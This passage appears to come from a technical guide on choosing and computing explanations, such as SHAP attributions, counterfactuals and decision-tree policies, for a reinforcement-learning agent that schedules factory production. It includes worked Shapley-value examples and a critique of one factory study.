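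Surveys also differ on which explanations suit which audiences. Gajcin and Dusparic list saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that mattered, for developers and experts, and counterfactuals for non-experts. Retzlaff and colleagues list saliency maps for end-users of a finished agent, and counterfactuals for reinforcement learning specialists during development and for both specialists and domain experts during training. The difference may come partly from their examples. Retzlaff and colleagues have a forestry robot in mind, and a tree highlighted in its camera image takes no effort to understand. We can't infer much from either list about planners reading a table of 33 numbers.

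The premise about "why this plan" is the weakest. A plan for the week is a long sequence of decisions, while an attribution covers one action in one state. A planner could read an attribution for every lot and still not know why the agent fitted in product 7 before returning to product 5. The argument does support a narrower claim, that when the inputs have familiar names, attributions quickly show an expert which quantities influenced an action and in which direction.

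### "Why product 8?" may mean "why not product 5?"

Retzlaff and colleagues, citing Tim Miller, note that people may prefer contrastive explanations. A planner who asks about product 8 in the middle of a run of product 5 probably wants to know why the run ended. If so, an attribution for product 8 alone doesn't quite address the planner's question.

Fischer and colleagues left out contrastive and counterfactual explanations because they wanted a simple account of why the agent created a plan. But their own literature review reports that people find such explanations easy to understand. The difficulties it lists are for engineers, who have to deal with large state spaces and, in some cases, features that must be specially generated. Leaving these explanations out therefore simplified the study, but did not necessarily make the account of the plan any simpler.

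Attributions can partly explain why the agent chose one action over another. Each action has its own score, so the engineer can subtract one action's attributions from the other's. In another invented example, the buffer duration of product 8 adds 0.30 to the score of product 8 and takes 0.20 off the score of product 5, so it contributes 0.50 in favour of switching. Having just made product 5 takes 0.10 off the score of product 8 and adds 0.25 to that of product 5, so it contributes 0.35 against. The planner sees one list of reasons for and against the switch, with almost no extra work. The list doesn't show the threshold at which the agent would have stayed with product 5, which only a counterfactual can supply.

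The claim that counterfactuals are impractical for realistic agents was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Gajcin and Dusparic had explained why methods built for loan applications don't transfer directly. An applicant's features are a fixed list, whereas an agent's state results from a sequence of earlier actions, and the agent pursues goals over time. A state with similar feature values may be impossible to reach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes a software library that addresses this problem and includes four methods. The demonstration uses a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, 38 features such as bike counts and shortages, and an agent trained with PPO. This setup is unusually close to the scheduling agent, which has 33 features and was also trained with PPO.

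GANterfactual-RL, one of the four methods, trains a network on recorded states to turn a state where the agent makes one decision into a similar state where it makes another. The three RACCER methods search through sequences of actions instead. They prioritize states that are few actions away, that the agent would probably reach under its own policy, and that it would reach reliably despite chance events.

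| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Share of realistic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | None | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% |

All four found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested. But the test was easier than the planner's question, because any change to the action counted as a success. An action there consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so a situation in which the agent moves nine bikes instead of ten would count. The planner instead wants the situation in which the agent makes product 5. The check for "realistic" results also covered only three rules about station capacity. The time limit on the planner's card is "within seconds", which rules out the searches unless the system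 runs them in advance for surprising changeovers. GANterfactual-RL is fast enough, but nearly one in five of its results broke a capacity rule, and somebody would have to filter those out.

RACCER-Rewind looks the most promising for a factory because it searches for earlier decisions that would have led to a different choice now. For example, it might show the planner that one more lot of product 8 the previous afternoon would have avoided the interruption. Planners can learn from this kind of explanation, which an attribution can't provide.

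### Explanations that leave out the objective

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, raise a different objection. They hold that most explanation methods show only how an input led to an output and omit the agent's intentions. Their scheme sorts explanations into orders, according to how much intention each one covers:

- A zero-order explanation covers a reaction to the current input. The buffer of product 8 was low, so the agent made product 8.
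- A first-order explanation adds the agent's current goal or internal disposition. The agent switched because avoiding criticality currently took priority over avoiding setups.
- A second-order explanation adds what the agent predicts about the intentions of others. A robot might wait because it predicts that a worker is about to cross its path.
- An Nth-order explanation adds what the agent believes others expect of it. The robot might keep to the right because people in the building do.
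- A meta-explanation describes how the explanation itself came about.

Feature attributions are zero-order explanations. The second and Nth orders don't apply to the scheduling agent because it doesn't model the intentions or expectations of anyone at the plant, so the dispute is about the first order.

Dazeley and colleagues concede that if an agent has one preset goal, users often know it already or can work it out by watching, so there is no need to explain that each action serves it. If users don't know the goal, the developers can add it to the explanation. The scheduling agent seems to fit this case because it maximises a single fixed reward and can't choose another, but that reward combines two conflicting aims, and which one prevails varies from one decision to the next. Fischer and colleagues accordingly interpret a switch as a case where criticality takes priority.

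This interpretation is useful, but the network calculates probabilities from 33 numbers and has no known switch between a "criticality mode" and a "setup mode". Any statement about its priorities is therefore a human reading of its behaviour and can be wrong. Because of this objection, attributions need a plain description of the reward, including the weight of setups, but the objection doesn't make them the wrong choice for this agent. It is much stronger for an agent that switches between goals, such as a robot that interrupts its cleaning to recharge, because the same input might lead to different actions depending on the goal.

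Replacing attributions with contrastive or counterfactual explanations would not alone meet the objection. Dazeley and colleagues list five zero-order questions about an agent's perception: what it perceived, how that contributed to the action, why it didn't lead to another action, what change in perception would have done so, and how the perceived state affected the outcome. A counterfactual such as "With a fuller buffer, the agent would have made product 5" still does not give the agent's goal. According to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022), existing methods mostly covered only a much simpler form of Dazeley and colleagues' framework, so a team that wants more may have to build it.

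### Consequences that arrive hours later

An attribution refers to the state when the decision is made, but a poor choice of product may not cause idle time until hours later. Bekkemoen concludes that feature importance methods can't explain an action by its long-term consequences and recommends reward decomposition or methods that show expected outcomes instead.

The gap is smaller for the scheduling agent because several of its features, such as 24-hour demand and buffer duration, are about the future. If the attributions point to these features, the planner learns that an approaching shortage influenced the choice. A game-playing agent that receives only the current screen has no such forecasts in its inputs.

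A more readable model wouldn't solve the problem either. Bekkemoen notes that even a policy written as a short decision tree doesn't explain long-term consequences, because it too only turns the current state into an action. The scheduling network outputs the next product, and the week's plan comes from running it repeatedly. To explain what a switch leads to, the team has to look beyond the policy to the factory or its simulation. The pair of simulator runs described earlier does this directly.

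*CausalXRL* (2026) offers a more ambitious alternative that learns causal models from records of an agent's experience. They yield a global graph of how the extracted quantities affect one another, and local models that a person can use to reason about what would have happened in a specific situation. The method predicted agents' behaviour accurately on four benchmarks, and participants' feedback suggested that the explanations could be useful. The case for learning a second causal model is less clear for a factory that already has a working simulator.

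### A rule for the first choice

The planner can fairly easily use Bekkemoen's recommendations to choose a method for each kind of question. Feature importance answers "why", but only in the sense of showing which inputs the agent responded to. For "why not", Bekkemoen suggests methods that compare the expected outcomes of actions. For "what if" and "how to", Bekkemoen suggests causal models, decision trees and generative models, which produce altered versions of a situation. For "how does it work", the suggestions include decision trees and selections of important situations.

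Decision trees come up often because one tree can answer several questions. Once an engineer has trained the tree to imitate the network's decisions, the branch that a state follows explains why the agent chose product 8, and the thresholds along that branch show what would have led to product 5. But the tree copies only the network's choices, perhaps for different reasons, and a tree accurate enough to trust may be too deep to read. A tree is worth trying with 33 named features and eight actions.

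These recommendations favour methods that other researchers have extended several times. That is some evidence that a method works, but little evidence that it helps a planner, particularly as most of the studies in the review evaluated their methods by calculation alone.

*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, starts from the part of the system that needs explaining. As Fischer and colleagues summarise it, this can be the model's logic, the reward, the state or the task, and methods such as SHAP explain the state. Qing and colleagues use almost the same four categories. The categories are useful for checking whether a method fits the expert's question, because a chart of the state won't resolve an objection to the reward.

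A feature attribution is the right first choice if the inputs are named quantities that the expert uses, the expert wants to know what influenced a particular action, and the expert knows the agent's objectives or gets a short description of them. In other cases, the question determines the choice:

- **"Why not the other option?"** Subtract the attributions of the two actions, or simulate both if the expert cares about the consequences.
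- **"What would have changed the decision?"** Use a counterfactual, provided that it describes a possible situation and arrives in time.
- **"Does the agent have the right priorities?"** Use reward decomposition if the agent supports it, and otherwise compare the parts of the reward in simulation.
- **"Can we rely on it in general?"** Use a policy summary or a tree that imitates the policy.

For the switch from product 5 to product 8, the planner should first get a short list of attributions for choosing product 8 over product 5, and a sentence on how the reward weighs setups against criticality. If the planner still disagrees with the switch, the engineers can run the simulator with and without it.

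## Choose between model-agnostic and model-specific methods

Several tools can produce the planner's list of attributions for the switch from product 5 to product 8, but their requirements differ. Some work from a log file, others need the network's weights, and a few need a new agent. The team should find out early which of these it can get, because a company that buys its scheduler from a supplier may receive only one recommended product per step.

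### Five levels of access

| Level | What the engineer can use | Methods that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour | A record of past states and actions | Counts of actions; a decision tree or random forest that imitates the record |
| Queries | The agent's output for any state the engineer submits | Permutation importance, LIME, KernelSHAP, many counterfactual searches |
| Gradients | The network's structure and weights | Input × Gradient, DeepSHAP |
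| Named internals | A specific component, such as an attention module or a forecast of each action's return | Attention maps, HIGHLIGHTS |
| Redesign | Permission to change the agent and train it again | Reward decomposition, policies that are readable by design |

LIME makes many small changes to one state, records how the agent responds, and fits a linear model to the responses. The fit gives the most weight to the changed states closest to the original, and the linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. Attention maps come from a module that makes an agent focus on parts of its input, so only agents built with that module have them.

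Methods at the first two levels are model-agnostic, and the rest are model-specific. The order of the levels is only approximate. HIGHLIGHTS compares Q-values (forecasts of each action's return), which an agent trained with Q-learning may expose without revealing its weights. A PPO agent such as the factory's normally has no Q-values, so even full access to its weights won't provide them.

Some queries also return more information than others. If the agent returns a probability for every product, an engineer can estimate a gradient without seeing any weights, by raising each feature slightly in turn and dividing the change in probability by the size of the increase. With 33 features this takes 34 queries, one for the original state and one for each feature. If the agent returns only its chosen product, nearly all of these small increases will leave the choice unchanged, giving an estimate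 of zero. KernelSHAP still works in that case if the engineer counts a choice of product 8 as 1 and any other choice as 0.

Fischer and colleagues say that an engineer who has only the agent's recorded decisions can train a random forest to imitate the agent, then explain the forest. If the engineer also knows the network's dimensions, Fischer and colleagues suggest training a new network of the same shape on the record, which they expect to be more informative, though still noisy. That expectation is questionable because two networks of the same shape can rely on quite different features. If the forest predicts the agent's unseen decisions better than the new network does, the forest would be the safer stand-in.

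### What Heuillet and colleagues recommended

Fischer and colleagues support their choice of SHAP and Captum by citing advice from *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020), but they describe that advice in two different ways. In their literature review, they describe it as a proposal to focus research on "global" approaches. When they justify their own methods, they describe it as a proposal to use "broad" approaches for real-world problems, which they say they follow by using model-agnostic frameworks.

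In the original sentence, Heuillet and colleagues ask for more "global-oriented approaches, which do not focus on a particular task or algorithm", and give LIME and SHAP as examples. "Global" is confusing here because elsewhere in the survey they use it for explanations of a whole model. With that meaning, the advice would exclude an explanation of a single changeover. The rest of the sentence shows that they mean wide applicability, so "broad" is the better paraphrase.

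Whether a method is model-agnostic is separate from how broadly it applies. Input × Gradient is model-specific because it needs a neural network policy with usable gradients, yet it works on agents trained with PPO or Q-learning, for scheduling or video games. Blurring small patches of the screen to see how a game-playing agent's output changes is model-agnostic because it only requires querying the agent, but it doesn't work on non-image inputs such as a table of stock levels.

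The sentence is also meant for researchers, because Heuillet and colleagues wanted them to develop such methods for reinforcement learning. They called Shapley values an interesting lead and wrote that it "may be possible" to generalise them to many agents, but they had not tested this. Some researchers had already applied SHAP to agents by then, and more have done so since. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, lists 13 works that explain an agent's actions with SHAP. Five of them use KernelSHAP, for example on agents that control traffic lights, and five use DeepSHAP, for example on agents that handle emergencies in a power grid. Saulières files all 13 under "model-agnostic approach", despite describing DeepSHAP as specific to neural networks. Fischer and colleagues also apply the label to the whole SHAP family.

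### Why broad methods suit deployed agents

The reasons Heuillet and colleagues give are more useful to a factory than the advice itself. Most of the methods they reviewed were designed for one task, usually a game or a robot, and had no obvious extension to other applications. Many also relied on assumptions about the environment or the learning algorithm. Saulières's survey gives further examples, such as tools for inspecting how a deep Q-network groups game situations internally, and methods that turn recurrent networks (which carry a memory from step to step) into small state machines. The factory uses PPO, which rules out the deep Q-network tools and the usual form of reward decomposition.

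A team with a table of named features has fewer methods to choose from than the size of the literature suggests. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features, but 32 of them produce saliency maps for agents that take images as input. Of the 22 that remain for an agent like the factory's, 15 use SHAP or LIME.

Developers also replace deployed agents. The scheduling agent's developers have already worked on several versions, and the next might use another algorithm or type of model. An explanation method that only needs to query the agent will still work after such a change. The planner keeps the same chart, and the engineer can explain the old and new agents on the same 50 states to check whether the new one relies on anything strange. The same code also works on a hand-written scheduling rule, which gives planners a familiar baseline. Fischer and colleagues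 recommend rechecking explanations regularly because conditions in a plant change, and this takes less work if the method doesn't have to be rebuilt first.

Model-agnostic methods also let analysts reuse their skills and software. Fischer and colleagues found that SHAP's plots worked without further programming, and an analyst who has used the library on sales forecasts can use it on a scheduling agent. A team often can't tell whether a specialised method is any better, because only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another method from the field.

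### The factory study needed the network itself

Fischer and colleagues, whose study is the running example in these steps, did not follow a model-agnostic procedure. The two methods they used, DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient, need the network's internals and so belong on the third level of access. They describe DeepSHAP as specific to deep learning models. The claim to a model-agnostic approach therefore applies at most to SHAP and Captum, which are toolkits that each contain several methods.

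The difference mattered in practice because the developers had trained the agent in a software framework called Ray, with a custom network that the explanation tools could not use. Fischer and colleagues therefore built a network of the same structure in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, and copied the original weights into it. The copy's predictions differed from the original's for five of the 103 rows in the data set.

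A copy with the same weights and structure as the original should give the same outputs, apart from rounding, so five mismatches suggest that the copy is missing some part of the original. Fischer and colleagues don't give a cause. One possible cause is that the copy lacks the mask that blocks product types the line no longer needs, so it could pick one of them. An engineer can test this by checking whether the product types the copy chose in the five mismatches were still needed.

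It would also help to compare the networks' probabilities, not just their chosen products. For example, the original and the copy might both rank product 8 highest, but with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A comparison of choices would count this as a match. But attributions explain the score, and the two networks' scores could differ for reasons the planner ought to know.

KernelSHAP can call the original agent, including its custom component, so the engineer would not have needed the copy and the five mismatches would not have arisen. It could also have explained the complete decision that the planner sees on the screen, including the effect of the mask. To do this, the engineer would have to recompute the mask whenever KernelSHAP changes a demand figure. Otherwise, KernelSHAP would test a hypothetical demand for product 8 with the mask computed for the real demand.

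The drawback of KernelSHAP is its computing time. An exact calculation would have to consider all 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) combinations of the 33 features, so KernelSHAP tries a sample of them. With 2,000 combinations and 100 rows of background data, it would evaluate the network 200,000 times to explain one decision. That is manageable for a small network that can process many states at once, but it may be far too slow for a large one while the planner waits. KernelSHAP would still have needed suitable background data, and it could have replaced only DeepSHAP. To replace Input × Gradient, the engineer would have needed the nudging procedure described above.

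DeepSHAP is still a reasonable choice here, because it is fast and the manufacturer had the weights. Fischer and colleagues advise using model-specific methods for debugging, or when knowledge of the model can reduce heavy computation, and model-agnostic methods when the specific ones are too narrow for the application. The weak point is the copy, which a reader who sees only the word "model-agnostic" would not think to ask about.

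### What methods built for reinforcement learning can add

Attributions leave out an action's consequences. Some methods designed for reinforcement learning include them, and there is some evidence that this helps people.

Heuillet and colleagues describe a method by Madumal and colleagues that explains actions through chains of cause and effect. People first draw a graph of how actions, quantities in the environment and rewards affect one another. The method then learns the strength of these links while the agent trains. To explain an action, it traces the path from the action to the reward. At the factory, an explanation might be that making product 8 refills its buffer, which keeps a final assembly station supplied and so avoids a penalty.

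In a user study with a video game, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour significantly better than people who received no explanation or only a list of relevant variables. They also rated the explanations more highly, but their trust in the agent did not improve significantly. This is a serious point against attribution methods, which provide something close to a list of relevant variables. The usual complaint about the method is that somebody has to draw the graph by hand, which is hard for many environments but fairly easy for a production line, where engineers already know that lots fill buffers and buffers feed stations.

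Few works in the field explain how an agent's actions play out over time. Saulières classifies 176 works as explanations of a policy, 90 as explanations of a single action and only 13 as explanations of a sequence of interactions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from research on classifiers, where methods explain either one decision or the whole model and sequences do not occur. A planner who wants to know why the whole of Tuesday went badly will find few specialised methods and may do better by running the simulator repeatedly, which only requires querying the agent.

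Model-agnostic methods can also mislead. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by replacing some of the state's values with others, which may produce a state that never occurs, such as one that records two different products as the last one the station made. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, warn that careless masking of this kind can make attributions unreliable. They instead average over states that the policy visits and that share the known values. Beechey, Smith and Simsek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". They base this on a theoretical analysis of what such values should measure for an agent.

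These criticisms concern how a method treats absent features. DeepSHAP has the same problem, so a team can't avoid it by switching from a method that queries the model to one that uses its weights. The only objection specific to model-agnostic methods is their computing time, which a faster computer can fix.

### Policies that are readable by design

The most radical alternative is a policy that is readable by design, such as a small decision tree. The model is its own explanation, so the two can't differ. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* adds that people can inspect a readable policy before deployment, which is a practical advantage in areas such as driving and medicine. An attribution method can only explain behavior in the states that somebody thought to test.

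Decision trees are a popular form. Saulières counts 17 works that train a tree to imitate an opaque agent and 10 in which the agent's policy is a tree from the start. In one of those 10 works, Silva and colleagues trained a tree with soft branches, which gradient-based learning can adjust, and then converted the branches into ordinary yes-or-no conditions. Saulières reports that these trees performed well compared with a standard neural network and that people in a user study found them more interpretable.

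Trees become harder to review as they grow. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 endpoints, and a planner could read all of it in a few minutes. A tree ten questions deep may have as many as 1,024. The planner can still follow the path for one changeover, but nobody will review the whole policy, so the advantage of inspecting it before deployment is mostly lost.

The scheduling problem shows why trees grow large. An ordinary node tests one feature at a time, such as whether the buffer duration of product 8 is below 0.2. The agent's decisions, however, depend mainly on criticality, which is demand divided by duration. No single test of demand or duration can express "criticality above 1", so the tree has to approximate that boundary with many single-feature tests, separately for each product.

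Some researchers use nodes that test a weighted sum of features:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ > 0

This solves the problem for one product, because criticality is above 1 exactly when demand minus duration is above 0. According to Saulières, Dai and colleagues used such nodes to imitate a neural network using only 1.1% as many parameters. But a model with few parameters can still be hard to read. With all 33 features, a single node could contain 33 weights, and the planner would again have to read a long table.

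An easier remedy is to give the tree eight more inputs, one criticality value for each product. Then "criticality of product 8 above 1" is a single test in terms the planner uses. If the tree only has to imitate the original agent, the engineer can add these inputs without changing the agent.

An imitation tree also needs enough examples of the interesting decisions. In the recorded data, the agent made 13 lots of product 8 and more than five times as many of product 5. A tree that always predicts product 5 would therefore match the agent on over 60% of the 103 decisions but miss every switch to another product. The engineer should simulate many more weeks and measure agreement on the switches separately.

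Qian and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes per environment and trained decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to imitate agents in two Atari games and a physics simulation. Trees generally did best, and linear regression was the weakest in most settings. Before training these models, Qian and colleagues used a neural network to compress the Atari screens into 16 numbers. A person can read a condition on the seventh number but can't tell what it means. The factory's named features avoid this problem.

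### Turning Shapley values into a policy

Attributions and readable policies can be combined. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses Shapley values to build a readable policy, with the aim of explaining the agent as a whole rather than single decisions. The method selects a small number of points near the boundary where the agent changes from one action to another and fits a linear formula to them, so that anyone can read the policy from the formula. Li and colleagues tested it with three learning algorithms on two classic control problems, and report that the readable policies performed as well as the originals and were more stable.

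The method is model-agnostic, but Qian and colleagues point out that it assumes well-defined features and only two possible actions. The factory's agent has well-defined features but chooses among eight products. One workaround would be to explain only whether the agent continues with the current product or switches, which is what the planner most often wants to know. Nobody seems to have tried this on a schedule, and a linear formula may again struggle with criticality unless the engineer supplies it as a feature.

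A later paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), extends the approach to many inputs and more than two actions. One of its formulas begins −0.00145 − 0.00109x₁ − 0.0109x₂ and continues with similar terms. Every step of the calculation is visible, but a planner would learn more from a bar chart with five named features.

### A combination for the factory

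For the scheduling agent, it makes sense to use both kinds of method for different jobs. DeepSHAP, run on the copied network, is quick enough to produce an explanation when a planner clicks on a changeover. KernelSHAP, run overnight on the original agent, can check a sample of those explanations, starting with the switches between products and the five states where the copy went wrong. Fischer and colleagues suggest applying a model-specific and a model-agnostic method side by side, though their study didn't do so.

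The two methods use different approximations, so small differences between their numbers are normal. If they rank different features as most important for a switch, the engineer should withhold both explanations from the planner until the reason is clear. If the company later buys an agent whose weights it can't see, the overnight check becomes the main method, and the planner's chart can stay the same.

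## Compute feature attributions for a reinforcement learning agent

KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient all start from one state and one score, such as the agent's probability of making product 8, and return a number for each feature. For the same decision they can return quite different numbers. A made-up score with three features is enough to show why:

score = 4·d·h + l

Here d is the demand for a product, h is the buffer's shortage of that product, and l equals 1 if the station made that product last and 0 otherwise. Demand and shortage affect the score only in combination, because a shortage doesn't matter if nobody needs the product. Today all three features are 1, so the score is 5. In the baseline, or reference situation, all three features and the score are 0. The task is to divide the 5 points among the three features.

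### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so all three have the same Shapley value, 1/3.

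In a model, the features take the place of the parties. We start from the baseline, switch the features to today's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each switch. The changes can depend on the order, so we repeat this for every order and average each feature's changes.

| Order of switching | Demand adds | Shortage adds | Last-product flag adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, h, l | 0 | 4 | 1 |
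| d, l, h | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| h, d, l | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| h, l, d | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| l, d, h | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| l, h, d | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

Demand and shortage have a joint effect of 4 points, which goes entirely to whichever feature comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 2 points on average.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

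φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain feature i. There are n features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have today's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For demand, the set {h} has weight 1/6 and the set {h, l} has weight 1/3. Demand adds 4 points to each of them and nothing to the other two sets, so its value is 4/6 + 4/3 = 2.

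Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** The values add up to the difference between today's score and the baseline score.
- **Symmetry:** Two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- **Nullity:** A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Linearity:** The values for a weighted sum of two scores are the weighted sums of the separate values.

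Because Shapley values are linear, an engineer can subtract the attributions for product 5 from those for product 8 to get valid Shapley values for the difference between the two scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies this idea to machine learning. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, with an additive form:

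g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the base value, the output we would expect without knowing any features. For the made-up score, g = 0 + 2z_d + 2z_h + 1z_l. LIME and several older methods have the same form, but Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements. The attributions must add up to the model's output, and absent features must get zero. A team needs the third requirement, consistency, to compare two versions of an agent. If a retrained agent responds more strongly to a low buffer of product 8 than the old agent did, whatever the other features are, then the attribution of that buffer must not fall.

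Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find the division natural. They gave online workers simple puzzles and asked them to divide the credit. In one, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. When both are present, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. The workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks. However, only 30 people answered the sickness puzzle and 52 answered the other, and unlike any planner, they all knew the complete rule behind the score.

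The proof also guarantees uniqueness only once we know v(S), the score with some features absent. A trained network has no such score because it always needs all 33 inputs, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the absent ones. Two tools can replace them differently and produce different numbers while both satisfying every property above.

### KernelSHAP step by step

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a line, or rather its equivalent in many dimensions, to the model's responses. To explain one decision, it goes through these steps:

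1. Draw a sample of coalitions. A coalition is a list of ones and zeros that marks each feature as present or absent.
2. Turn each coalition into complete inputs. Present features keep today's values, and absent features take theirs from the background data, a set of reference states.
3. Run the model on these inputs and average its output for each coalition.
4. Fit the additive formula g to the averages by weighted linear regression.
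5. Read off the coefficients, which are the estimated Shapley values.

The weights in the fourth step make the result a Shapley value. For a coalition with k of the n features present,

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 33 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of about 0.03, and a coalition of 16 has a weight of about 0.0000000001. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most because they show what one feature does alone and what is lost without it. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full coalition, which forces g to match the model exactly in those two cases. LIME fits a similar formula, but its weights come from a rule of thumb, so its coefficients may not add up to the score.

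In the three-feature example, the six coalitions between empty and full each have a weight of 1/3. The model's score is 0 for demand alone, 0 for shortage alone and 1 for the flag alone. It is 4 for demand with shortage and 1 for each of the other two pairs. No additive formula can match all of these scores. With coefficients of 2, 2 and 1, g predicts 2 points for demand alone, but the model's score is 0. These coefficients still give the smallest squared error of any that add up to 5.

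The attributions depend on the baseline. If the reference situation is a bad week in which the buffer is always short, h is 1 there too, so demand gets 4 points, shortage gets none and the flag still gets 1. This is reasonable, since a shortage doesn't distinguish today from the rest of such a week. An attribution is therefore incomplete without a description of the background data. A planner who wonders why a run of product 5 ended may get the most useful numbers from a background of states in which the agent continued the run.

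### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids most of KernelSHAP's model runs by working backwards through a neural network, one layer at a time. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. For each neuron, DeepSHAP calculates a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input, and then multiplies the multipliers along the path from the score back to each feature.

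The example score needs a small rewrite before we can try this, because ordinary neurons add their inputs instead of multiplying them. The network

score = 4 · max(0, d + h − 1) + l

gives the same score as the original formula whenever the features are 0 or 1. For the baseline, the sum inside the neuron is −1 and the neuron's output is 0. Today the sum is 1 and the output is 1. The input rose by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. Demand rose by 1, which gives it 1 × 1/2 × 4 = 2 points. Shortage also gets 2, and the flag gets 1, so DeepSHAP reproduces the Shapley values.

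DeepSHAP doesn't always match the exact Shapley values. If the shortage is only 0.5, the score from the neuron falls to 2. Neither demand nor shortage raises the score alone, so the exact Shapley values are 1 and 1. DeepSHAP instead splits the 2 points in proportion to how far each feature moved, giving 1.33 to demand and 0.67 to shortage. Lundberg and Lee describe this step as a linear approximation, and a deep network contains many such steps. Both splits add up to 2, so a correct total doesn't show that the split is correct. Software usually repeats the calculation for many reference inputs, called the background sample, and averages the results. Fischer and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which larger background samples made the values more stable.

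### Input × Gradient

Input × Gradient needs neither coalitions nor background data:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The second factor is the gradient of the score f. In the example, the gradient is 4h = 4 for demand, 4d = 4 for shortage, and 1 for the flag. All the features are 1, so the attributions are 4, 4 and 1.

These attributions add up to 9, although the score is only 5. The extra 4 comes from the interaction between demand and shortage. When the method computes the gradient for demand, it holds the shortage fixed and attributes the whole joint effect to demand. It does the reverse for the shortage, so it counts the same 4 points twice. It would count the joint effect of a product of three features three times. The attributions correctly show how much the score depends on each feature, since it would fall by 4 if either demand or the shortage alone dropped to zero. But they don't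 show what share of the score each feature contributed, so converting them to percentages would be misleading.

This affects the factory's agent, whose reward depends on demand divided by buffer duration. If the network has learned that interaction, the Input × Gradient attributions will generally not sum to the score.

Input × Gradient also uses a fixed baseline of zero, even when zero is not a sensible value. For stock in the planner's simple urgency score, it gives −15, while the Shapley value is −6. If the engineer had first subtracted the average from every stock figure, Input × Gradient would also give −6. The problem is worse for the eight flags for the last product, because seven of them are 0 at any given time and so get an attribution of zero. Input × Gradient therefore can't show that the agent chose product 5 partly because the last product was not product 8, which DeepSHAP did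 show in the factory study.

Input × Gradient's one advantage besides speed is that it evaluates the network only at the real state. Both SHAP methods mix values from different states, which can cause serious errors.

### Choose which output to explain

Unlike a classifier, which has one obvious output to explain, an agent has several. For agents with separate actions, Beechey and colleagues recommend explaining the probability of each action. They found that earlier applications had explained the action number instead, which gives meaningless results because SHAP averages outputs. The scheduling agent's actions are numbered from 0 to 7, and the average of action 4 (product 5) and action 7 (product 8) is 5.5, which doesn't correspond to any product.

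When Input × Gradient is used to explain a probability, it returns tiny numbers when the agent is most certain, because the probability then barely changes with the network's raw score. When the agent is 50% sure of product 8, its probability changes at a rate of 0.25 per unit of that product's raw score. At 99%, the rate is only 0.0099. Explaining the difference between the raw scores of products 8 and 5 avoids this problem and fits the planner's question about the switch.

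Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that an engineer can explain: the agent's behaviour, the return it actually gets, and a prediction of that return. Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and shows a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table shows the Shapley values, which in this example are the same for the sign's direction and its distance.

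| What the values explain | Each feature at junction 1 | Each feature at junction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn that the vehicle makes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Actual return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the best guess is that the vehicle turns either way with probability 0.5. The sign raises the probability of one turn to 1, and the two features share the increase. At the first junction, the sign makes no difference to the return because both routes are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, and a random choice would reduce the expected return from 9 to 4. The predicted return is measured against an average forecast of 8.5, so the features of the first sign lower it and those of the second raise it.

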